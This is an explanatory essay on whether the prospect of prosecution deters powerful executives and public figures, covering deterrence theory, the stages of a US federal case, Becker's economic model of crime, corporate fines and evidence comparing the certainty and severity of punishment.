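# Does the Prospect of Prosecution Deter Powerful Technology Executives and Public Figures?

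## What deterrence means and how a case against a powerful person proceeds

Deterrence means preventing crime by threatening punishment. Most research on it concerns ordinary crime such as theft and assault. It is much less clear how far the findings apply to chief executives, company founders and senior officials, because they can pay for the best lawyers and sometimes influence the laws they are subject to.

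Executives in the United States have good reason to fear the sentence they could receive for fraud but less reason to fear being prosecuted, which makes deterrence hard to judge. In 2024 a federal judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to 25 years in prison for fraud and conspiracy (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*). Yet in 2025 federal prosecutors brought fewer white-collar cases than in any year since at least 1986 (Wiggins and Palma, 2026, *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do*), even though federal prosecutions of all kinds rose by 5.5 percent (Wiggins, 2026, *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers*).

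### Deterrence and the other purposes of punishment

Punishment can prevent crime in several ways, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin distinguishes in *Deterrence*. In general deterrence, people refrain from an offence because they see others punished for it. In specific deterrence, the punished person refrains from offending again because of the experience, though Nagin reads the evidence as showing that prison leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it. Incapacitation prevents crime without changing anyone's mind, because a person in prison cannot commit most crimes outside it. Retribution, by contrast, justifies punishment by what the offender deserves, whether or not it prevents any crime.

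Officials tend not to separate these purposes of punishment. After Bankman-Fried was sentenced, the US Attorney, Damian Williams, said that the sentence would stop him from ever committing fraud again, which is mostly a claim about incapacitation. Williams also called it a message to others that "justice will be swift, and the consequences will be severe", which is a claim about general deterrence. A long sentence may be deserved, and may keep one man from committing another fraud, without changing any other executive's decisions.

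Williams promised speed and severity. The classical theory adds a third property of punishment, certainty, which many criminologists consider the most important. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction. Severity is the size of that sanction, such as years in prison or the amount of a fine. Speed, which criminologists call celerity, is the time from offence to sanction. The theory goes back to two eighteenth-century writers. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Essay on Crimes and Punishments* that certainty prevents more crime than severity does, and that any punishment harsher than needed to outweigh the gain from the crime is tyranny. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that legislators must increase a punishment to compensate when it is uncertain or distant. A few very long sentences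 could make up for a low rate of prosecution if Bentham was right, but will mostly fail to if Beccaria was.

The certainty of punishment depends on the chance that an offence is detected, the chance that a detected offence is charged, and the chance that a charge leads to conviction. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators learn of one offence in five and refer half of those to prosecutors, who charge a quarter of the referrals, and that nine defendants in ten are convicted. The chance that an offence ends in conviction is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9, or a little over 2 percent. Doubling any one of the first three figures would double the result, but as Nagin points out, the deterrent effect need not be the same at each stage. One reason is that an arrest by itself can bring informal sanctions, penalties imposed outside the courts such as dismissal, lost reputation or the disapproval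 of colleagues. A person with much standing to lose may fear these more than the sentence.

Deterrence also depends on how likely a person thinks punishment is. Tyler (2024) notes that this perceived likelihood is often far from the true one, and that behaviour follows the perception. The judge in the Bankman-Fried case, quoted by No BS Bitcoin in *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud*, said the defendant regretted "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". On that view, the severity of the law did not deter him because he did not expect to face it.

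### White-collar crime and the elite offender

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the term "white-collar crime" in a 1939 lecture. His definition covered offences that people of "respectability and high social status" commit as part of their work. Scholars never agreed on that definition or any other, according to the encyclopedia entry *Crime* (2001), but most discussions still start from it. Criminologists of Sutherland's day explained crime largely by poverty and its effects. In *White-Collar Criminality*, Sutherland (1940) objected that they had drawn their theories from a biased sample. Fewer than 2 percent of the people who entered prison in a year came from the upper class, partly because upper-class offences went instead to civil courts, or to boards and commissions that issued warnings and orders to stop.

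Sutherland attributed the privileged position of business offenders mainly to the respect others had for them and to their class's influence on how legislators wrote the law and officials applied it, rather than to bribery. His evidence consisted of scattered examples, which he offered as illustration, not proof. They established that official records miss a good deal of business crime, but not how much.

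Sutherland's remedy for the gap in the records is more doubtful. He wanted to count conduct as criminal if a court would probably have convicted, even if no court had tried the case. That rule makes sense for estimating the volume of crime, but it is a poor way to describe particular people because it lets the writer decide guilt in place of a jury. Beccaria had already insisted that nobody is a criminal until found guilty. Only a conviction establishes a crime, not an allegation, a charge or a settlement.

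The US Department of Justice, by contrast, classifies white-collar cases by the type of offence. Its category includes tax fraud, health care fraud, identity theft and antitrust violations, whether the offender is a clerk or the head of a bank. The historic low in white-collar prosecutions is therefore only indirect evidence about prosecutions of powerful people.

An elite offender is a person who offends through a senior position in business or public life and has unusual resources for defending themselves. This is narrower than either of the earlier definitions. A chief executive who deceives investors qualifies, as does a minister who sells contracts. Most of Sutherland's fee-splitting surgeons would not, nor would a billionaire who drives drunk, since that offence is unrelated to the position.

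### The stages of a federal case

A case has to survive a long series of decisions before anyone goes to prison. The crime must first be detected, and much white-collar crime probably never is. Unlike a shopkeeper who has been robbed, an investor in a company with false accounts may suspect nothing for years. Sutherland counted the weakness of such victims among the main causes of the offenders' relative immunity. A victim who does find out may prefer repayment to punishment. In one short series of embezzlements known to a surety company, which insures employers against theft by staff, 90 percent were not prosecuted because prosecution would have interfered with recovering the money.

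The FBI and other agencies investigate, and a case can end at this stage for lack of evidence. When a large company is involved, its outside lawyers often do much of the investigating and report the results to the government. This is expensive. The cosmetics company Avon spent about $350 million investigating a foreign bribery matter that it then settled for $135 million (O'Sullivan, 2022, *Is the Corporate Criminal Enforcement Ecosystem Defensible?*).

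Investigators who think they have a case refer it to prosecutors, usually in one of the regional US Attorney's offices. The prosecutor can charge, ask for more investigation or issue a declination, which is a decision not to charge a case that investigators have referred. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* set the test. Prosecutors should go ahead if they believe that the conduct is a federal offence and that the admissible evidence will probably secure a conviction and sustain it on appeal. They may still decline a provable case on any of three grounds:

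- The prosecution would serve no substantial federal interest.
- Another jurisdiction, such as a state, can prosecute effectively.
- An adequate non-criminal alternative exists.

Deterrence is one of nine factors for judging the federal interest at this stage. Others include the seriousness of the offence and the department's current priorities. The same document allows a prosecutor with sound evidence against a very popular political figure to bring the case even while doubting that a jury would convict. But it does not require the prosecutor to do so, and nobody can enforce the principles in court.

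More referred cases end at the prosecutor's decision whether to file charges than at any other stage. *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that obtains Justice Department case records, found that prosecutors filed charges on 24 percent of white-collar referrals in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year. Outsiders can learn little from a decision not to charge, because it may reflect weak evidence, a lack of staff or a state prosecutor with a better claim to the case. The Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process* explains that a defendant can be convicted in both the federal and state systems, so a state can also bring its own case after a federal charge.

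To bring a felony charge, prosecutors must normally persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens, that the evidence is enough to require a trial. The defendant then enters a plea. According to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, more than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty, often in return for fewer charges or a recommendation of leniency. The rest can ask the judge to exclude evidence, and a well-funded defence can contest a great deal before trial. Prosecutors may also drop the charges. If the defendant is acquitted, the government cannot appeal or try the person again in federal court for the same offence.

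After a guilty plea or verdict, the court's probation office reports on the offender and the judge imposes a sentence, which may combine prison, a fine and restitution to victims. White-collar cases are slow to reach this point, currently taking about three years on average, according to TRAC's figures. The defendant can then appeal, and a successful appeal may undo the conviction. Bankman-Fried's appeal failed in June 2026, as ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

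Clemency is the last way to avoid or reduce punishment. The president can grant a pardon, which forgives an offence, or a commutation, which shortens a sentence. Bankman-Fried applied for a pardon in the week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News (*Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). Few ordinary defendants, such as burglars, could hope for much from clemency, but it may be worth planning for if a defendant has money and political friends.

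### Criminal and civil enforcement

Much business misconduct never goes through these steps, because the law also allows civil cases. Only the government can start a criminal case, and it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, a regulator or an injured party sues, usually for money or an order to stop, and generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. A defendant who loses a civil suit does not go to prison for it. A civil settlement is not a finding of guilt, and many defendants settle without admitting anything.

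The prosecution usually also has to prove what the defendant knew and intended, which is hard when an executive gave general instructions, subordinates carried them out and lawyers approved the documents. This requirement has limits, though. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have admitted evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would have got their money back. The appeals court answered that fraud doesn't require intent to cause a loss, and that he was guilty if he obtained the money by deceit, even if he may have sincerely hoped to return it.

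Companies are far easier to convict than the people who run them. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. O'Sullivan compares convicting a company under this standard to "shooting fish in a barrel with a cannon". But a company cannot go to prison, and a conviction can destroy it, along with the jobs of people who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002. The criticism that followed pushed the Justice Department towards the deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors charge a company but dismiss the charge if it meets set terms for an agreed period. The company typically pays a penalty, helps the investigation and reforms its internal controls, sometimes under an outside monitor. A non-prosecution agreement is similar,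 but prosecutors file no charge.

The policy has since become more generous to companies that come forward. In March 2026 the department issued its first corporate enforcement policy to cover all its criminal cases, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. A company that reports its own offence can now obtain a declination from any part of the department. This is closer to a settlement than to a dropped case because, as The Washington Times (2026) noted, the company must still give up its gains and compensate victims.

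O'Sullivan cites the law professor Brandon Garrett, who found that only 134 of 497 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2018, or 27 percent, came with prosecutions of individuals. So far, this record gives little support to the argument that such agreements produce evidence against individuals that prosecutors would struggle to find alone. A 2015 department memorandum told companies to identify the people responsible if they wanted credit for cooperation, but individual prosecutions did not noticeably increase. O'Sullivan suspects that incentives are the reason, since the lawyers who investigate a company may owe their work to its executives, and prosecutors who have already settled with the company have little reason to put the settlement at risk.

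These figures are consistent with TRAC's finding that companies made up only 44 of 4,332 white-collar defendants in the 2024 fiscal year, because the two describe different populations. Nearly all white-collar defendants are individuals, but most do not run large companies. When a large company settles, its managers usually face no charge.

O'Sullivan also points out that companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid conviction once prosecutors are investigating them, but that the threat may be too remote to prevent the offence. Cooperation after an offence is therefore weak evidence that the threat deterred anyone beforehand.

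### The problem of unobserved crime

Deterred offences and undetected ones both leave no record, so the fall in white-collar prosecutions could mean either that executives have become more honest or that the government has stopped looking. Comparing places with strict and lax enforcement does not solve the problem because, as Nagin explains, crime also affects enforcement. A wave of fraud may lead to more prosecutions, making strict enforcement and high crime appear together.

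A natural experiment avoids part of this problem by using an outside event that changed enforcement for some people but not others. If a court ruling weakens prosecutors in three states and misconduct then rises there but not in neighbouring states, the ruling is the likely cause. The researcher still needs a measure of misconduct that does not depend on how hard prosecutors are looking, which is often the hardest thing to find for crimes committed in boardrooms.

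## The theory of the calculating offender, and how wealth and power change it

Beccaria and Bentham assumed that people weigh what they stand to gain from a crime against what they might suffer for it. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) turned this idea into a formula, and most economic work on deterrence still builds on it. Becker thought criminals had the same basic motives as everyone else but faced different gains and losses. Executives face very unusual ones, so the model is a good place to start.

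### Becker's model

In the model, a person commits an offence if

(1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Y − f) > U₀

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the probability of conviction, as the offender estimates it.
- Y is the income from the offence, counting satisfactions such as excitement or the approval of peers as well as money.
- f is the punishment, expressed as the sum of money whose loss would hurt the offender equally.
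- U is a utility function, which converts an amount of money into how much the person values having it.
- U₀ is the utility the person could get by using the same time and resources lawfully.

The left side averages two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The offender either escapes conviction and keeps all of Y, or is convicted and left with Y minus the punishment. Raising p or f lowers the left side, so either change should discourage some offences. The expected penalty is p × f, the probability of the sanction times its size.

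Becker thought critics caricatured this kind of theory. He claimed only that offenders respond to incentives roughly as if they knew the true odds and did the sums in their heads.

### Certainty, severity and the taste for risk

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, but that no prominent theory explained why. His own model can explain this only if offenders like risk.

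The reasoning takes a few steps. Suppose that p rises by 1 percent. Expected utility falls by 1 percent of p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. If f rises by 1 percent instead, expected utility falls by about 1 percent of p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar to someone who has already lost f. Dividing both by p × f shows that certainty has the larger effect when

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

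The left side is the average value of the dollars that the punishment takes away. Most people value a dollar more when they have fewer, so the last dollars lost hurt the most. The right side is therefore larger, and severity deters more. The inequality can hold only if extra dollars become more valuable as a person gets richer. Economists call this a preference for risk, because such a person would accept a fair bet that most people would refuse.

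Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, give an example with a $500 fine and a 50 percent chance of having to pay it, which makes the expected fine $250. Raising the chance to 60 percent or the fine to $600 brings the expected fine to $300. But the $600 fine spreads the possible outcomes further apart, so a person who dislikes risk fears it more than the 60 percent chance, while a person who likes risk fears it less.

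Becker accepted the common belief that raising the chance of conviction deters crime more than an equal percentage rise in punishment. He concluded that offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. But if executives dislike financial risk, as most people seem to, the simple model implies that a longer sentence or larger fine would deter them more than an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction.

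Mungan and Klick describe an experiment on a white-collar offence that gives this worry some support. Michael Block and Vernon Gerety had university students and prison inmates bid for contracts, with the chance to raise their profits by rigging the bids. They varied the likelihood and size of the penalty. Students responded more to increases in its size, while inmates responded more to increases in its likelihood. Neither group consisted of executives, and the setting was artificial, but the result suggests that what deters prisoners may not deter people who run companies.

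### Other reasons why certainty may matter more

Becker's formula reduces punishment to a single sum of money. Prison and disgrace differ from a monetary loss in ways that can make the certainty of punishment matter more, even to people who dislike financial risk.

Discounting is one reason. People usually give less weight to a cost the further away it is. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, suppose that each year in prison is equally unpleasant, with a cost of c, and that a person discounts the future at a yearly rate r. The total cost of s years, seen from the start of the sentence, is then

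d(s) = c + c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + … + c/(1 + r)^(s−1)

Each extra year of a sentence adds less to the expected punishment than the one before, because the offender discounts later years more heavily. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten raises its discounted severity by only 62 percent, while doubling the chance of serving the five years would raise the expected punishment by 100 percent.

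Much of the harm from prison may also come at the beginning. Polinsky and Shavell mention humiliation and brutal treatment early in a sentence, and the stigma of having been in prison at all. They imagine someone for whom the first year in prison does 200 units of harm and every later year does 10. With a 50 percent chance of a ten-year sentence, the expected harm is 145. Lengthening the sentence by 20 percent, to twelve years, raises it to 155, but increasing the probability by 20 percent, to 60 percent, raises it to 174.

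They suggest that this pattern fits white-collar offenders, whose disgrace and lost earning power may depend little on the length of the sentence. This seems plausible, though they offer it as a judgement, not a finding. If they are right, an executive may dislike financial risk and still respond more to the probability of prison than to its length.

The pattern also weakens an economic argument for saving on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and giving them very long sentences. If every year in prison hurts equally and offenders don't discount future years, a 24 percent chance of five years deters as well as a 30 percent chance of four years and costs less to enforce. But for someone who suffers mainly in the first year, the government can lower the probability only to 28.75 percent before deterrence falls. It saves little on enforcement and has to pay for more prison years per offender.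 Polinsky and Shavell conclude that moderate sentences imposed with a relatively high probability may be the better policy for white-collar crime.

Offenders can also lose their gains when they are convicted. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* (Klick and Mungan, 2014) shows that when a model includes this possibility, responding more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity does not necessarily mean that offenders like risk. *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (Eide, 1997) describes an earlier model by Brown and Reynolds with the same implication. In that model, a person who starts with wealth W has W + g after a successful offence and W − f after a conviction, where g is the gain and f is the loss from punishment.

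If conviction also takes away the gain, a larger gain makes the probability of conviction matter more relative to the other penalties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud would bring an executive $90 million, and that conviction would take all of it away and impose further losses worth $10 million. If the executive is neutral about risk, a small rise in the probability of conviction has ten times the effect of an equal percentage rise in the further losses, because conviction would take away $100 million in total and the further losses are only $10 million of that. Most of the extra effect disappears if the gain has already gone into salaries, houses and trusts that the courts cannot reach.

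### A worked example

The chances of detection, charge and conviction multiply together, as in the earlier illustration. This example adds the length and timing of the sentence, and all its figures are invented. Suppose that the chance of detection is 1/3, the chance that prosecutors charge a detected offence is 1/5, the chance that a charge leads to conviction is 4/5, and the sentence is five years. The overall chance of conviction is

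1/3 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 4/75, or about 5.3 percent

Five years is 60 months, so the expected penalty is 60 × 4/75, or 3.2 months in prison. The table shows the expected penalty when one or more of the figures change, first without discounting and then at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The sentence starts immediately except in the rows with a delay.

| Case | Expected months, no discounting | Expected months, discounted at 10 percent |
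|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chance of detection doubled | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Sentence doubled to ten years | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Five-year delay before prison | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Ten-year sentence after a five-year delay | 6.4 | 2.7 |

If offenders discount future punishment, doubling the chance of detection deters them more than doubling the sentence, and a five-year delay removes 38 percent of the expected penalty. Ten years in prison starting five years from now then weigh about as much as five years starting today, so the delay almost exactly cancels the doubling of the sentence. Without discounting, the two doublings have the same effect and delay has none.

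These results depend heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent, doubling the sentence would raise its discounted severity by 86 percent, and the five-year delay would remove only 14 percent of it. Polinsky and Shavell cite criminologists who believe that offenders tend to live more for the present than other people. Many executives rose by planning years ahead, so discounting may be a weaker reason to favour certainty and speed when deterring them than when deterring burglars.

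Disgrace is probably a stronger one. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the disgrace of conviction is as bad for an executive as five more years in prison, however long the sentence is. Ignoring discounting, the expected penalty doubles from 3.2 to 6.4 months. Doubling the chance of detection would then raise it to 12.8 months, but doubling the sentence would raise it only to 9.6.

Informal sanctions can begin before conviction, and Becker noted that his model could include the costs of arrests and trials that end without one. If disgrace begins with the charge, the chance of suffering it is 1/15 rather than 4/75. A higher charging rate would then increase the whole expected penalty, while a higher conviction rate would not increase the part that comes from disgrace.

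In this example, prosecutors already win four cases in five, so winning more of them can raise the expected penalty by at most a quarter. Charging every detected offence could raise it as much as fivefold, although the weaker cases would surely lower the conviction rate.

### Whether wealth makes people easier or harder to deter

Becker measured the loss from a prison sentence by the earnings a prisoner gives up and the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. He concluded that people who could earn more outside generally lose more from the same sentence. Wealthy people also tend to have more lawful ways to make money. Eide thinks informal sanctions may have a stronger effect than formal ones. A chief executive with a large salary and a good reputation should therefore be easier to deter than a person with neither.

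Some formal models lead to the opposite conclusion. Eide explains that economists commonly assume people become more willing to take a gamble of a given size as they grow richer. A $1 million fine that might ruin a shop owner would hardly affect a billionaire. In these models, if the punishment has a fixed monetary value, greater wealth increases offending.

The two predictions conflict because they rest on different assumptions about f. A fixed fine matters less to a richer person, but a fixed prison term may matter more. The theory therefore gives a fairly clear reason to rely on prison and disgrace rather than fines for rich defendants, but it cannot show whether rich people offend more or less overall.

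Wealth and power also change the other terms in the formula. Eide notes that people differ in their ability to conceal an offence, defend themselves in court and engage good lawyers, all of which lower p. A senior position can also raise the gain. Someone who controls a company's accounts can take or create far more money than a cashier, and a rise in the share price may enrich an executive without any theft. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites research by Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, which found that chief executives whose stock options were already worth exercising were more likely to misreport earnings.

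Another invented example shows that these advantages can cancel the greater fear of prison. Suppose an executive would suffer ten times as much from a five-year sentence as an ordinary offender would, but good lawyers reduce the chance of a charge from 1/5 to 1/20 and the chance of conviction once charged from 4/5 to 2/5. The overall probability of conviction falls by a factor of eight, so the executive's expected penalty is only 1.25 times as heavy as the ordinary offender's. If the executive stands to gain twice as much from the offence, and values the money as highly, the executive has more reason to commit it.

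Disgrace may also do less harm than the first prediction assumes. Admati and colleagues cite evidence from Egan, Matvos and Seru that financial advisers found to have committed misconduct get new jobs relatively easily. Mungan and Klick point out that stigma does most of its harm with the first conviction, so it should do much less to restrain people who already have one. By the same logic, an executive with an unblemished reputation should fear exposure more than one whose reputation has already suffered.

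### Why a fine on the company may not reach the manager

When a company is fined for a manager's offence, its shareholders usually bear the cost. The argument so far has assumed that the offender does. Suppose a chief executive owns 1 percent of the shares and earns a $5 million bonus from sales made through bribery. If the company later pays a $200 million fine, the executive's shares lose about $2 million in value. The executive still gains about $3 million, or more if the executive sold the shares before anyone discovered the bribes.

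The standard answer is to make the fine large enough that the company stops its employees from offending. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that this is enough only when managers share the company's interests or do as they are told. Otherwise, the state must also give the company reasons to police its own people. A company can make offences harder to commit, for example through financial controls. It can also monitor and investigate employees, report them to the government, and dismiss or otherwise punish them. The threat of liability may also convince employees that the company will take these steps, including those it would rather avoid once an offence has happened.

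Harsh penalties can lead companies to monitor themselves less, because a company that investigates itself may find the evidence that leads to its own punishment. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, attributes this argument to Jennifer Arlen and others. Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that had done everything required would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that on average, over detected and undetected offences, it paid for the harm it caused. If misconduct caused $10 million of harm and the chance of detection was 1/3, the company would pay $30 million.

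Admati and colleagues study cases in which breaking the law remains profitable for a company even after expected fines. In their mathematical model, a manager divides limited resources between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it, and the company sets the manager's stock-based pay to maximise profit after fines. If the pay contract stayed the same, a large increase in fines would generally reduce the harmful activity. But the company can change the contract and so undo much or even all of the effect. A larger stake in the profits gives the manager enough reason to break the law without the board asking.

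Fining the manager personally does not necessarily solve this. The company can offset the fine by increasing the manager's shareholding, promising reimbursement or buying insurance. Admati and colleagues also criticise reduced fines for companies that report themselves, because the discount makes the original misconduct more profitable. Prosecutors, however, have been moving towards more leniency for these companies. In 2026, the US Attorney's office in Manhattan introduced a policy under which a company that reports its own fraud can avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture, even if senior leaders took part. The Justice Department maintains that such leniency prevents misconduct. Admati and colleagues show how it could encourage misconduct instead, but they assume that enforcement is too weak to make crime unprofitable, so they cannot tell from their model how often enforcement is that weak.

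Fines on large companies look small relative to the companies' size. Coffee cites Brandon Garrett's finding that fines on public companies from 2001 to 2012 averaged 0.04 percent of the companies' market value. Facebook's shares rose by 1.8 percent on the day in 2019 when the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion civil penalty against it. The rise is weaker evidence that the penalty was small than it may seem, because share prices often fall earlier, when investors first learn of a likely case. By the day of the announcement, they may have expected something worse.

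Prison differs from a fine because nobody can serve a sentence for someone else. A company could pay a manager more for taking the risk, but a manager who dreaded prison would demand a great deal. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) believes that civil liability and private pay arrangements have limited effects on managers, which is one reason people look to criminal law. Coffee agrees that executives can be deterred, but senior ones are much harder to identify as offenders and to prosecute.

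Coffee gives the example of a junior manager who bribes foreign officials to win business. Senior managers have some idea of the bribery but never authorised or encouraged it. Prosecutors would probably fail to convict them of helping or conspiring, so the senior managers have a reason not to find out more. They can also press subordinates to meet targets without mentioning bribes. In Becker's terms, authority over subordinates lets a senior manager keep much of the gain while lowering the probability of conviction. Coffee proposes denying incentive pay to the senior managers of a convicted company while it is on probation, so that they lose something even when nobody can prove what they knew.

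### How optimism defeats the calculation

The theory of the calculating offender assumes that a person considering an offence thinks about being convicted. According to *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022), most scholars still rely on a theory in which people pursue their narrow self-interest and fully weigh every expected gain and loss. Laboratory experiments have given economists reasons to doubt that people decide this way. Eide reports that people do not always choose in line with standard expected utility theory, including in an experiment that offered them hypothetical burglaries.

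Some departures from the theory do little to undermine it. When Eide replaced expected utility with a model in which people distort probabilities, the predicted responses to punishment kept the same direction. Optimism about avoiding detection is a more serious problem because it can reduce the perceived probability almost to zero. If the executive in the worked example puts the chance of detection at 1/30 when it is really 1/3, the expected penalty falls from 3.2 months to about ten days. Doubling the sentence then adds only another ten days, and an executive who is certain of never being caught would ignore a sentence of any length.

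Optimism also complicates the case for certainty, because behaviour follows perceived risk. Doubling the real chance of detection changes nothing if the executive still believes it is 1/30. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, argues that, with so many companies and so few enforcers, optimistic managers will be deterred only if they see conviction as a real possibility. He thinks this requires prosecutors to bring and win visible cases in many industries, against people whose situation looks familiar to others in the same business. Interviews with convicted executives fit his account of optimism. Buell doubts that longer sentences could make up for too few convictions, because federal guidelines already recommend very long sentences for many white-collar crimes.

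## Research on crime in general: certainty, speed and severity compared

The belief that certainty deters more than severity comes mainly from research on robbery, burglary, drug offences and other street crime. Nagin reviewed that research in 2013 and found the evidence for certainty much more convincing and consistent than the evidence for severity. He restated his conclusions in the later chapter *Deterrence*. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call the evidence for deterrence mixed. They report considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive lawful work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

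Later reviews have not changed this ranking much. Tyler puts the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Doleac (2023) covers only how to reduce reoffending, so her review is of limited use for predicting what a first offender would do.

### Police numbers and the chance of being caught

The best evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes from sudden changes in policing made for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. According to an account that Nagin cites, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but crimes like fraud changed less. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied the area around the National Mall in Washington, D.C., where police reportedly increased their presence by half whenever the government raised its terrorism alert level. It did so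 four times between March 2002 and July 2003, and crime in the area was significantly lower during the alerts.

Experiments give similar results. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned extra patrols to some high-crime spots in Minneapolis. Roughly doubling patrols reduced calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13 percent. A later review of nine such evaluations found significant reductions in seven, and no sign that much crime had moved to neighbouring streets.

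Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by acting as sentinels, whose presence stops people from attempting a crime, rather than by catching people afterwards. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls found no increase in arrests, perhaps because most victims call well after the offender has left. Nagin also doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much.

This makes the findings hard to apply to executives, because enforcement against corporate fraud consists almost entirely of investigating it afterwards, not patrolling to prevent it. The nearest equivalents of a sentinel are probably auditors and bank examiners who can look at the accounts while managers are still preparing them. Fraud's smaller response to the loss of the Danish police is what one would expect if patrols do little to prevent it. This suggests that patrols were never a large part of a fraudster's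 risk of being caught, but fraudsters may still respond to that risk.

### Being caught and being convicted

Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of the legal consequences that follow. He words this more narrowly than the usual claim that certainty matters more than severity, because the supporting research is almost exclusively about the chance of apprehension. That research does not show that people commit fewer crimes when prosecutors win a larger share of their cases, or when the law requires judges to imprison everyone they convict.

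The distinction between being caught and being punished may not matter much for a burglar. Police take him to a cell and usually pass the case to a prosecutor, and his family and employer soon find out. Criminologists call the deterrent effect of these social consequences "fear of arrest". For an executive, being caught might mean a request for documents, then an internal investigation and a civil settlement that the company pays, while the executive stays in the job. Even when investigators refer the case to prosecutors, a charge is unlikely, as TRAC's figures showed. Catching more executives may deter few of them if so little happens to those who are caught.

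David Weisburd and two colleagues randomly assigned people who owed court-ordered fines to different methods of collection. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin concludes from this that certainty deters only if the certain consequence is unpleasant, though it need not be drastic.

### Whether longer sentences deter

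Studies of severity have to separate deterrence from incapacitation. One method is to compare people who are free but face different sentences for a new crime. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending at age 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones. The fall they found was too small to distinguish from zero. Randi Hjalmarsson studied young men across the United States as they reached the age at which their state treated them as adults. Their estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

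California's "three strikes" law had a larger effect. Under it, people who already had two convictions for certain serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third offence. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had one such conviction and had stood trial for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were otherwise similar, and arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group facing the third strike. The law did deter crime, but the effect was modest for such a severe penalty. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

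The clearest evidence that more severe punishment deters crime comes from Italy. In July 2006, parliament passed a collective pardon to relieve overcrowded prisons. It took up to three years off sentences for most crimes committed before May of that year, and almost 22,000 prisoners left prison on August 1. But a former prisoner who committed another crime within five years and received a sentence of more than two years for it would also have to serve the time that the pardon had taken off.

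This created a natural experiment. Suppose two men with the same sentence were freed on the same day, one with a year left to serve and the other with two. If each then committed a robbery that carried ten years, the first would face 11 years in prison and the second 12. The only reason for the difference would be that the first man had entered prison a year earlier, and entry dates were close to random.

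Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 of these former prisoners for seven months, during which 11.5 percent returned to prison on a new charge. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the probability of returning by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.4 percent of the average rate. They calculated the expected sentence by adding the average original sentence of 39 months to the average suspended sentence of 14.5 months, so one month is about 1.9 percent of the total. These figures give an elasticity of −0.74, which is the percentage change in reoffending for a 1 percent increase in the expected sentence. A sentence 10 percent longer would therefore reduce reoffending by about 7 percent over seven months. They estimate a smaller effect over a full year, with an elasticity between −0.43 and −0.47.

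These effects are large, but Drago and colleagues estimated them by assuming that a shorter prison stay made no difference to reoffending. Every extra month of suspended sentence also meant a month less in prison before release, so they could not separate the two effects. If time in prison makes people slightly more likely to reoffend, as Nagin thinks possible, the shorter stay caused some of the fall in reoffending and the deterrent effect is smaller than estimated. Other research, including a study of prisoners in the US state of Georgia, found that longer stays reduce reoffending, which would make the deterrent effect larger than estimated.

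Drago and colleagues found that the effect was about a third as large as the average for people with original sentences of more than 69 months, and they could not distinguish it from zero. They also warn that their results may not apply to people who have never been to prison.

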